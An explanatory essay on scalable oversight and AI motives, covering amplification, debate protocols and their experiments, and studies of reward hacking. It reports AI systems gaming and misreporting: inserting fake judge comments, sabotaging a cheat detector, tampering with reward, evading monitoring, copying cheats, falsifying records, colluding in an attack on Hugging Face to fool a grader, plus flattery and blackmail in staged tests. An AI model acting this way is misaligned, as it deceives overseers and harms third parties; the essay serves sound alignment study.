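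In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They fear that the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. Training agents to satisfy reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may look unlike human ones, and human reviewers may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which was the weakness of voting among copies in Christiano's scheme.

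A reader of Leike's essay added that judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, too many for anyone to check them all.

The companies are going ahead quickly. OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company said in September 2026 that its agents were already doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki believes that nobody is prepared for self-improving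 AI, and that OpenAI will hold back from building larger systems if it has to but can't make the world safe alone.

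## Whether people can oversee work they cannot judge unaided

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. Christiano's programme depends on such methods. So does the laboratories' plan to have AI do alignment research, at least until people have good reason to trust the AI.

Yudkowsky wrote his most detailed criticism of amplification in March 2018 and later published it, interspersed with Christiano's replies, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He complained that Christiano's answer to one difficulty usually made another worse, and that he couldn't see any single version of the scheme that avoided them all.

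### Good people running a program nobody understands

Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If someone outside asks the man what he would like for dinner, his own tastes do not affect the reply. Similarly, thousands of decent people could each carry out one small step of a program without any of them knowing what the program was for, and their decency would not affect what it did.

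Yudkowsky asked what an amplified team would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who each worked for a single day, passed questions around and never saw the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

Christiano replied that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is searching hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak assistants that did no such searching, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning people could run a dangerous search without realising it, and that amplification would work only if it could raise ability without such a search.

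So they agreed about the logic, and the objection remains as a condition the scheme has to meet. That condition is awkward because someone would have to recognise a harmful search spread across thousands of small steps.

Yudkowsky also doubted that deep thinking can be split into short pieces. He imagined assistants who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for an engineer to use it. If the assistants had an IQ of 90, he wasn't sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel. He thought they could perhaps run a program that did the inventing, but then nobody in the team would understand the result well enough to tell whether it served a good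 purpose.

The limit was one day because developers need many examples of what a person does, and they can't collect enough if each example takes a month. Christiano conceded that amplification could never do better than letting a person think for as long as she liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers that way. To test whether the thinking could be split up, he proposed finding simple tasks about which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions, and then running the experiment.

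### How exact a copy has to be

Yudkowsky was most interested in amplification's use of imitation. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to get a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that it solves cubes, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid it, because the copy would write only what she would have written.

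Copying a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to copy a person exactly would have to be superintelligent, so developers would need an aligned superintelligence before they could begin. The safety of a less exact copy depends on what it gets wrong. He would have trusted one that was just like Christiano but slightly less clever, whereas a copy that merely seems human to other humans offers no protection against anything humans can't detect.

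Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach and said he wasn't counting on it. He expected copies that made plenty of mistakes but did not search for anything harmful. To catch hidden additions like the phone signals, he wanted an overseer smarter than the AI being trained, with access to its internal workings. He also wanted ways to find situations in which a model would behave badly. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone persuaded him that either was impossible.

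They had also discussed training a million different imitators and removing the dishonest ones by comparing their predictions with what real people did. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take 14 million samples, each a full day of somebody's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work in total. Christiano thought a cleverer method would need far fewer, but he no longer favoured the idea. He said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the plan fail.

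The objection about imitation has weakened in one respect, because pretraining on human writing produced models that imitate people fairly well without first being superintelligent. But developers then train those models with reinforcement learning, which brings back the X-and-only-X problem. A mild example is a coding model that passes its tests while hiding a change from the grader. Christiano's two remedies are still research problems.

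The exchange was friendlier than it may sound here. Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use and admitted that he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align an AI either.

### Two AIs and a judge

Two months after Yudkowsky wrote his criticism, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed another way to give the overseer better information in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person picks the copy that gave more true, useful information as the winner, and both copies are trained to win. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

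The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, because any lie gives the opponent something to refute.

Irving and colleagues gave the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, or most other relevant considerations. She follows a single line of argument, but each side has attacked what it thinks is the other's weakest point, so an answer that survives would probably have survived other objections too.

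Computer scientists have a precise way to describe how much this could achieve. They call a problem P if a computer can solve it reasonably quickly, and NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a sudoku. Training an AI to imitate people resembles P, since people have to produce the answers. Training it on people's ratings resembles NP, since they only have to recognise a good answer. Debate with perfect players reaches a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. In symbols, Alice is right about a question q if

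∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

which means that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H agrees with her.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks her how many are in the lower half-million and how many are in the upper. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so she has to lie about at least one half, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge has only done some addition and checked one number. For primes with up to a hundred digits, the same debate would take about 330 rounds.

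But Alice and Bob would have to know the correct count at every stage, which no computer could work out for hundred-digit numbers. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never gets the last small question wrong. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem only as an analogy. They also worried that people might keep the beliefs they held before the debate, and suggested taking a majority vote among several judges.

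Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. It fell to 74.4 percent when the program arguing for a false digit didn't have to name that digit in advance and could switch to another. Neither program could misrepresent a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

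### A flaw that nobody can find

Christiano and Beth Barnes later tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Their *Debate update* (2020) describes how dishonest debaters dodged questions, or made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for these tricks. To deal with ambiguity, for example, an AI debater could question a saved copy of its opponent, which would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute and so could not adjust its answers to suit.

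But then they ran into a problem they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick mathematical test proves that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, which is far beyond any computer. If the judge picks one claim to examine, the dishonest debater splits it into two smaller claims in the same way.

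Suppose an argument breaks down into 1,024 small steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. If they examine one step at random, it will be sound 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the judge can hardly tell this argument from one of the same size with no false steps. In both cases she hears one debater say that the argument holds and the other say there must be a mistake somewhere.

She could learn to distrust this particular trick with factors, but Barnes and Christiano found, more worryingly, that they could construct such arguments for every physics problem they were studying. A dishonest debater picks a plausible supporting claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He then supports that claim the same way, and so on. Either he ends up defending true claims, or he collects enough false assumptions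 to prove whatever he wants.

Honest arguments also had problems. An expert may know the answer from long experience, but explaining it to a beginner can take dozens of steps, each of which has to be right. In some of the honest arguments, the judge had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to reach the right verdict, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check or would still hold despite a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments. Amplification has the same weakness because it also relies on trees of small steps, which is partly why Christiano turned to imitative generalisation.

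### Putting odds on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. At the end a person checks one small claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's figure was from the truth.

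Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps that must all be true, that one is false, and that neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. He can therefore reject her conclusion without naming the bad step. If Alice picks a step at random and says that his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

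0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can profit only if she knows something about the steps that Bob doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that prevent this on average, using a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's own.

The difficulty comes when Alice is honest. All ten steps may be true, and Bob can still give each of them 90 percent and say that the conclusion is false. She will catch him out, but he was only slightly wrong about any one step, so she earns very little. Her argument has to be one that Bob can't reject without being badly wrong somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability, and measure it with a number ρ:

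chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance of error in any of the supporting claims. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to leave no majority, so ρ is 4. For ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10.

The difference matters a great deal. In a debate with d levels below the original question, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least

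1 / ρ^(d+1)

With three levels, that figure is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the chain of steps. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice well below it, and the theorem's limit on his computation grows with the square of the precision he needs. By that limit, the chain would take him about 1,500 times as much computation as the drug argument. The limit also grows more than eightfold with every extra claim Alice makes at each level, so she can't make an argument sturdier by adding evidence without greatly raising the limit.

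The result also assumes that an honest Alice knows whether every claim that might come up is true, that people judge the smallest claims correctly, and that Bob has the same abilities as Alice. Because of this last assumption, the proof doesn't cover a debate between a strong model and a much weaker one. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

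When no robust argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim rather than risk accepting a false one. This is sensible for safety, but it means that an expert's long and delicate argument fails, and Barnes and Christiano had hoped to find a way for overseers to trust such arguments. The method's usefulness will depend on how many important questions have answers supported by plenty of independent evidence. Whether a disputed medical treatment works may well be such a question, but whether a new AI system is safe might depend on a single overlooked fact.

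### Splitting problems among people

Christiano had wanted to settle the argument about short pieces of thinking by experiment, and Ought, a nonprofit research group, ran several experiments with human volunteers and contractors. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one from autumn 2018, in which people worked on programming problems for ten minutes at a time, each taking over notes and code from a stranger. The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The work went better when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

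One of the people behind the trial thought they had learned little from it about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor result.

Ought then turned from solving problems to checking arguments. In the trial that Ought (2020) reported, judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true from false. Results were better than chance when other participants could check the supporting claims, one or two levels down. But participants disagreed so much about which steps were valid that the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the participants' verdicts.

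Ten minutes is much less than a day, so these trials don't refute Christiano, but they don't support him much either. The teams of AI agents that now carry out research also give him little support, because those agents work for days and read one another's results. Yudkowsky's objection about splitting up deep thought remains largely untested.

### Judges who watched a debate

Researchers have tested debate much more thoroughly. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge has to decide whether to believe it, roughly as anyone who asks a chatbot for advice does.

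The experiments from 2022 to 2024, many of which used questions about a long story, gave mixed results. Very short debates did not help the judges, but longer ones did when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, the advantage mostly shrank or disappeared. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters if the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and human consultants often misled judges by withholding the relevant evidence. Some of debate's early success therefore came from showing the judge the right quotation, which is useful but will not help with work that is hard to understand.

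Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these complications by letting the judge see the whole problem and not requiring any model to defend an answer it considered wrong. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles by itself and the judge could solve 12.5 percent.

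Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, it raised scores by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to spotting right answers and spotting wrong ones, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just summarising them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

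They also found that letting the two sides answer each other added no measurable benefit. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism. In theory, debate gets its great power from many rounds of reply, so these judges were benefiting from a much simpler process than the one Irving and colleagues had analysed.

The results of the largest recent test with people are less encouraging than the paper's title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and asked each to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science or technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100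 words each.

In the debate group, the proportion of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while in the consultancy group it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group's improvement was unlikely to be due to chance alone. But that group began ten points behind the other, and a group with an unluckily low start would tend to improve on a second try anyway. More importantly, after hearing both sides, people did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

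Carro and colleagues also tested whether using several judges would help. When groups voted, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. Participants who said they were at least 85 percent confident were right three times out of four, so an overseer could improve accuracy by ignoring less confident judges, though that would leave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

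Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding more judges did not help. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while in mixed panels they were more likely to give up a wrong one.

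### When the debaters train to win

In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to persuade the judge, and reward hacking arises during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that ordinary human feedback can teach a model to give convincing but wrong answers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate would prevent reward hacking when the judge is an AI. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. They could tell when the model was fooling the judge because they had the correct answers, which the judge never saw.

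Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's answers got worse. The model had learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions, and was doing so about 90 percent of the time before a third of the training was complete. The judge's own remarks shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The fake comments did not take over, and the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer. At its best, the model got 74.7 percent of new problems right, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the accuracy lost by training with the weak judge instead of the true answers. That gain of about two percentage points is small. It matters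 more that the model stayed near its best as training went on, because nobody could tell when to stop training on problems without known answers.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as a training method, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won nearly every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, and they think a debater will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Telling the critic to admit when a solution was correct made no difference, because it was still rewarded for objecting. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and bluffed. Adding a round in which the first player could reply partly fixed these problems.

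Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether an answer was right or wrong. The critic learned this only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. This casts some doubt on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A debater may know the truth and still find it easier to win by pointing out imaginary mistakes. They also describe a similar project by another team in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect that the other team's problems were too easy for its model.

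The gap between the model and its judge was also small, since the judge could solve 66.7 percent of the problems itself. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examined the effect of widening the gap in four contests between an overseer and a stronger AI: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance for a gap of a given size, but in all four contests the overseer did worse as the other side grew stronger. Developers might keep each gap small by having each model oversee a slightly better one, but this would require more hand-overs that could fail.

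Some researchers doubt that people should judge a contest between AIs. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AIs work through their disagreement together, as people do with a mediator, and reports better results than standard debate. The reasoning is that a sophisticated lie and the truth may both be too complicated for a human judge to tell apart. But cooperation is vulnerable if the two AIs share an error or an interest in misleading the judge.

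### A result that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use human judges and train the debaters intensively to persuade them, using either the judges' own decisions or a model of those decisions. The questions would be ones that the judges could not answer but the researchers could, such as whether a large program contains a planted fault or how an unpublished clinical trial turned out. The researchers would train some debaters specifically to make obfuscated arguments. They would then repeat the experiment with the same judges and increasingly strong debaters.

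The main measure is how often judges approve a false answer from a debater trained to get it approved. If that rate stayed very low as debaters improved, and judges still accepted most true answers, Christiano's hope would have solid support. The second condition matters because judges could avoid every false approval by rejecting everything. If false approvals rose steadily as debaters improved, whatever the rules, people could oversee AI somewhat beyond their own level but would have no reason to expect the method to keep working.

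Even the good result would cover only questions whose answers somebody already knew, so overseers of a superintelligence would have to trust that the trend continued beyond those questions. They would also be judging a model by its arguments, and a model with hidden motives could argue honestly for as long as doing so served those motives.

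## Whether training on reward produces the intended motives

Even if people could judge every piece of an AI's work correctly, training would reward the right behaviour regardless of the motive behind it. A model that wanted to help its users could do the same work and earn the same rewards as one that wanted high scores, or one that had some other goal and was pretending to be helpful. Christiano's programme needs a model that wants to help its users, and so do laboratories that plan to hand alignment research over to AI.

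### A wrong signal and a wrong goal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which had weakened the main reward that was limiting flattery. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked fine. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

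In that case the training signal was wrong. People often click thumbs-up when a chatbot flatters them, so training rewarded flattery and the model learned to flatter.

A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward signal is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the standard example in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent earned reward only for getting the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent had become good at the game, but it had learned to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

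Researchers call the two problems outer and inner alignment. Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms in 2019, now describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Inner alignment means ensuring that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. Debate and amplification are attempts to solve outer alignment. They don't directly help with inner alignment, because they aim to improve the reward, and a model can learn the wrong motives even from a correct reward.

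A rough calculation shows how the two are connected. Say that, before reinforcement learning, a model is a thousand times more inclined to act as an honest worker than as a reward seeker, which does whatever scores best. Either would do 90 percent of the tasks properly. In another 2 percent, the grader has a fault that only the reward seeker would exploit, so their average rewards are 0.90 and 0.92. If the formula for RLHF with a penalty β applies to motives as it does to answers, training multiplies the odds of getting a reward seeker by

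exp( (0.92 − 0.90) / β )

With β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of a reward seeker by about 2.7, and the honest worker is still some 370 times more likely. With β = 0.002, which means much harder training, the factor is about 22,000, and the reward seeker is 22 times more likely. If the developers repair the grader, both earn 0.90 and the factor is 1, so the odds don't change however hard the developers train.

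The calculation simplifies real networks by assuming that training selects between two fully formed sets of motives. It still explains why small faults in a reward matter more as developers do more reinforcement learning, and why, even with a perfect reward, earlier training would determine which motives the model ends up with.

### What people expected

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI expected that even a faultless reward would produce wrong goals, because training corrects a goal only if the goal causes mistakes. Hubinger argues that there is a lot of money in AI that can do long real-world tasks, such as running a company, and that training on those tasks rewards a model for gaining resources and influence. He thinks enough of this training will probably produce an agent with consistent long-term goals of its own, and that most such agents would pretend to be aligned so that training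 did not change those goals. Once an agent is pretending, its rewards no longer depend on its goals, so the goals can drift anywhere. At the beginning of 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10 to 15 percent to a milder possibility, that reinforcement learning would bring out a bad character the model had picked up from its pretraining data. He gave 5 to 10 percent to pretraining alone producing a misaligned model, and has since cut that to 1 to 5 percent.

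Christiano had long accepted that a capable model might behave well only to get through training. He hoped developers could deal with this by checking more than the model's outputs and by adversarial training. But adversarial training can remove a hidden goal only if somebody can stage a situation that brings it out. A model that turned on people only when it saw the prime factors of RSA-2048 would pass every test, because nobody can produce those factors. A real model might wait for an opportunity that developers couldn't convincingly fake. Christiano knew this, but thought simple precautions might be enough until AI was well beyond human level.

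In September 2026 Christiano sounded more worried, writing that developers currently train their agents "to get as much reward as they can". He said it had long seemed possible that this would lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggested the danger was more than theoretical. A month earlier, in *Returning to ARC*, he had written that even people who are optimistic about monitoring, or about removing the incentives for a takeover, typically expect those methods to break down eventually, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. He expects the methods to fail at about the same time, so having several may not help much.

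### When cheating changes the rest of the model

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on whether learning to cheat changes how a model behaves in other ways. They took a pretrained model, told it about ways to cheat on coding tests, and trained it in coding environments where those tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

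Ordinary RLHF on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This is probably because a model that breaks a rule to win reward learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while a model that has permission to cheat does not.

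This is some of the clearest evidence that reward does not determine motive. The two versions earned the same reward for the same behaviour, but a sentence in the instructions changed what they learned from it. This should worry anyone who assumes that a model will want to do whatever it was rewarded for, but it is also encouraging because the sentence was easy to add.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a larger experiment, training a model the size of its Opus series in 80 environments that the company knew were open to cheating. After this training, the model made unauthorised attacks in simulations of recent security incidents, which it had never done before. In one simulation it carried on after describing its target as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But where there was no obvious grader,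 the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current task.

Both experiments show that a modest flaw in the reward signal, such as a test that is easy to fool, can produce a much worse motive than a preference for easy tests. The researchers left the flaws in place on purpose, so the experiments do not show that a model would learn a wrong goal from a correct signal. Developers try to find and fix such flaws, but Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

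### Cheating in company

Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied trained models with fixed weights in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code to fit the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

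Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The teams had read in their instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and Vaid traced most of the difference to that one sentence. When agents working alone read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not read it.

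Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70 percent compared with 32), although most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

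The way the record labelled someone else's cheat would matter a lot to an agent that wanted its work accepted, but not to one that simply wanted to follow its instructions. Many of the agents gave the acceptance as their reason. Vaid also examined the internal state of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect when the model had been given permission to cheat. The scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. Seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

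But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct solution failed, and language models readily copy a method that works. That would explain why so many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. Vaid's results fit a motive like "get the work accepted", but they can't establish that the agents had this motive, or show which part of training produced it.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So training a model on reward need not make it copy cheats, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why. But he tested only one of Anthropic's models, and he mentions another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

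Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, but agents can also find one themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checking program accept a statement it had not proved. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

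### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described findings from six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned.

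Many of the agents could not complete their tasks in the way their instructions required, but they soon found another way to produce the right answers. They believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. That was the main reason for the attack. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read their records, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

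The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was against the rules and unethical. It also shows that they were concerned with the grader and thought little about deceiving people, though some learned to falsify parts of the records that people would later read. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in about 7 percent of the records, and all of it was small-scale testing.

All this looks like the pursuit of reward that Christiano described. But many agents also took risks that were likely to ruin their own scores, to find out something useful to the others. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have no reason to do that. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that is the explanation, the agents had learned to help other agents, which was useful in training, and did so where nobody wanted it. That would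 be closer to the CoinRun agent running to the right than to a simple pursuit of reward.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so this remains a guess. The material was also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warned that their account of the agents' reasoning might be too charitable.

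### Teaching a model better motives

Hubinger's assessment in November 2025, eight months before the attack, was much more optimistic about current models. He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person, and said he would probably pick Claude. The bad behaviour researchers had found was easy to recognise. Models wrote down their bad reasoning, misbehaved openly and mistook invented scenarios for real ones. If that were the whole problem, he thought, alignment would be about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and developers would manage. He feared it might be more like the Apollo programme, but saw little evidence either way. He worried most about training on long tasks in the real world, which had hardly begun.

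Redwood Research's more pessimistic assessment of current models includes a harder-to-spot example, in which an AI starts copies of itself to review its work and sometimes gives them instructions that lead to a much gentler review. The writer suspects this comes from a general habit of playing down problems that the AI learned in training.

The best evidence that developers can improve a model's motives comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first investigated why Claude Sonnet 4 and other models of the period had misbehaved in staged dilemmas. They concluded that faulty rewards were not the main cause. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own in a fictional office scenario, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including a lot of science fiction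 about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of staged dilemma surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The AI acted rightly in both sets of examples, so the explanations must have made most of the difference.

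The researchers did better still with examples in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asked Claude for advice, though these hardly resembled the test. They worked as well as the largest set of staged temptations with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

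They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, the two together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In others, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In the earlier calculation, this changes the odds before training on reward begins.

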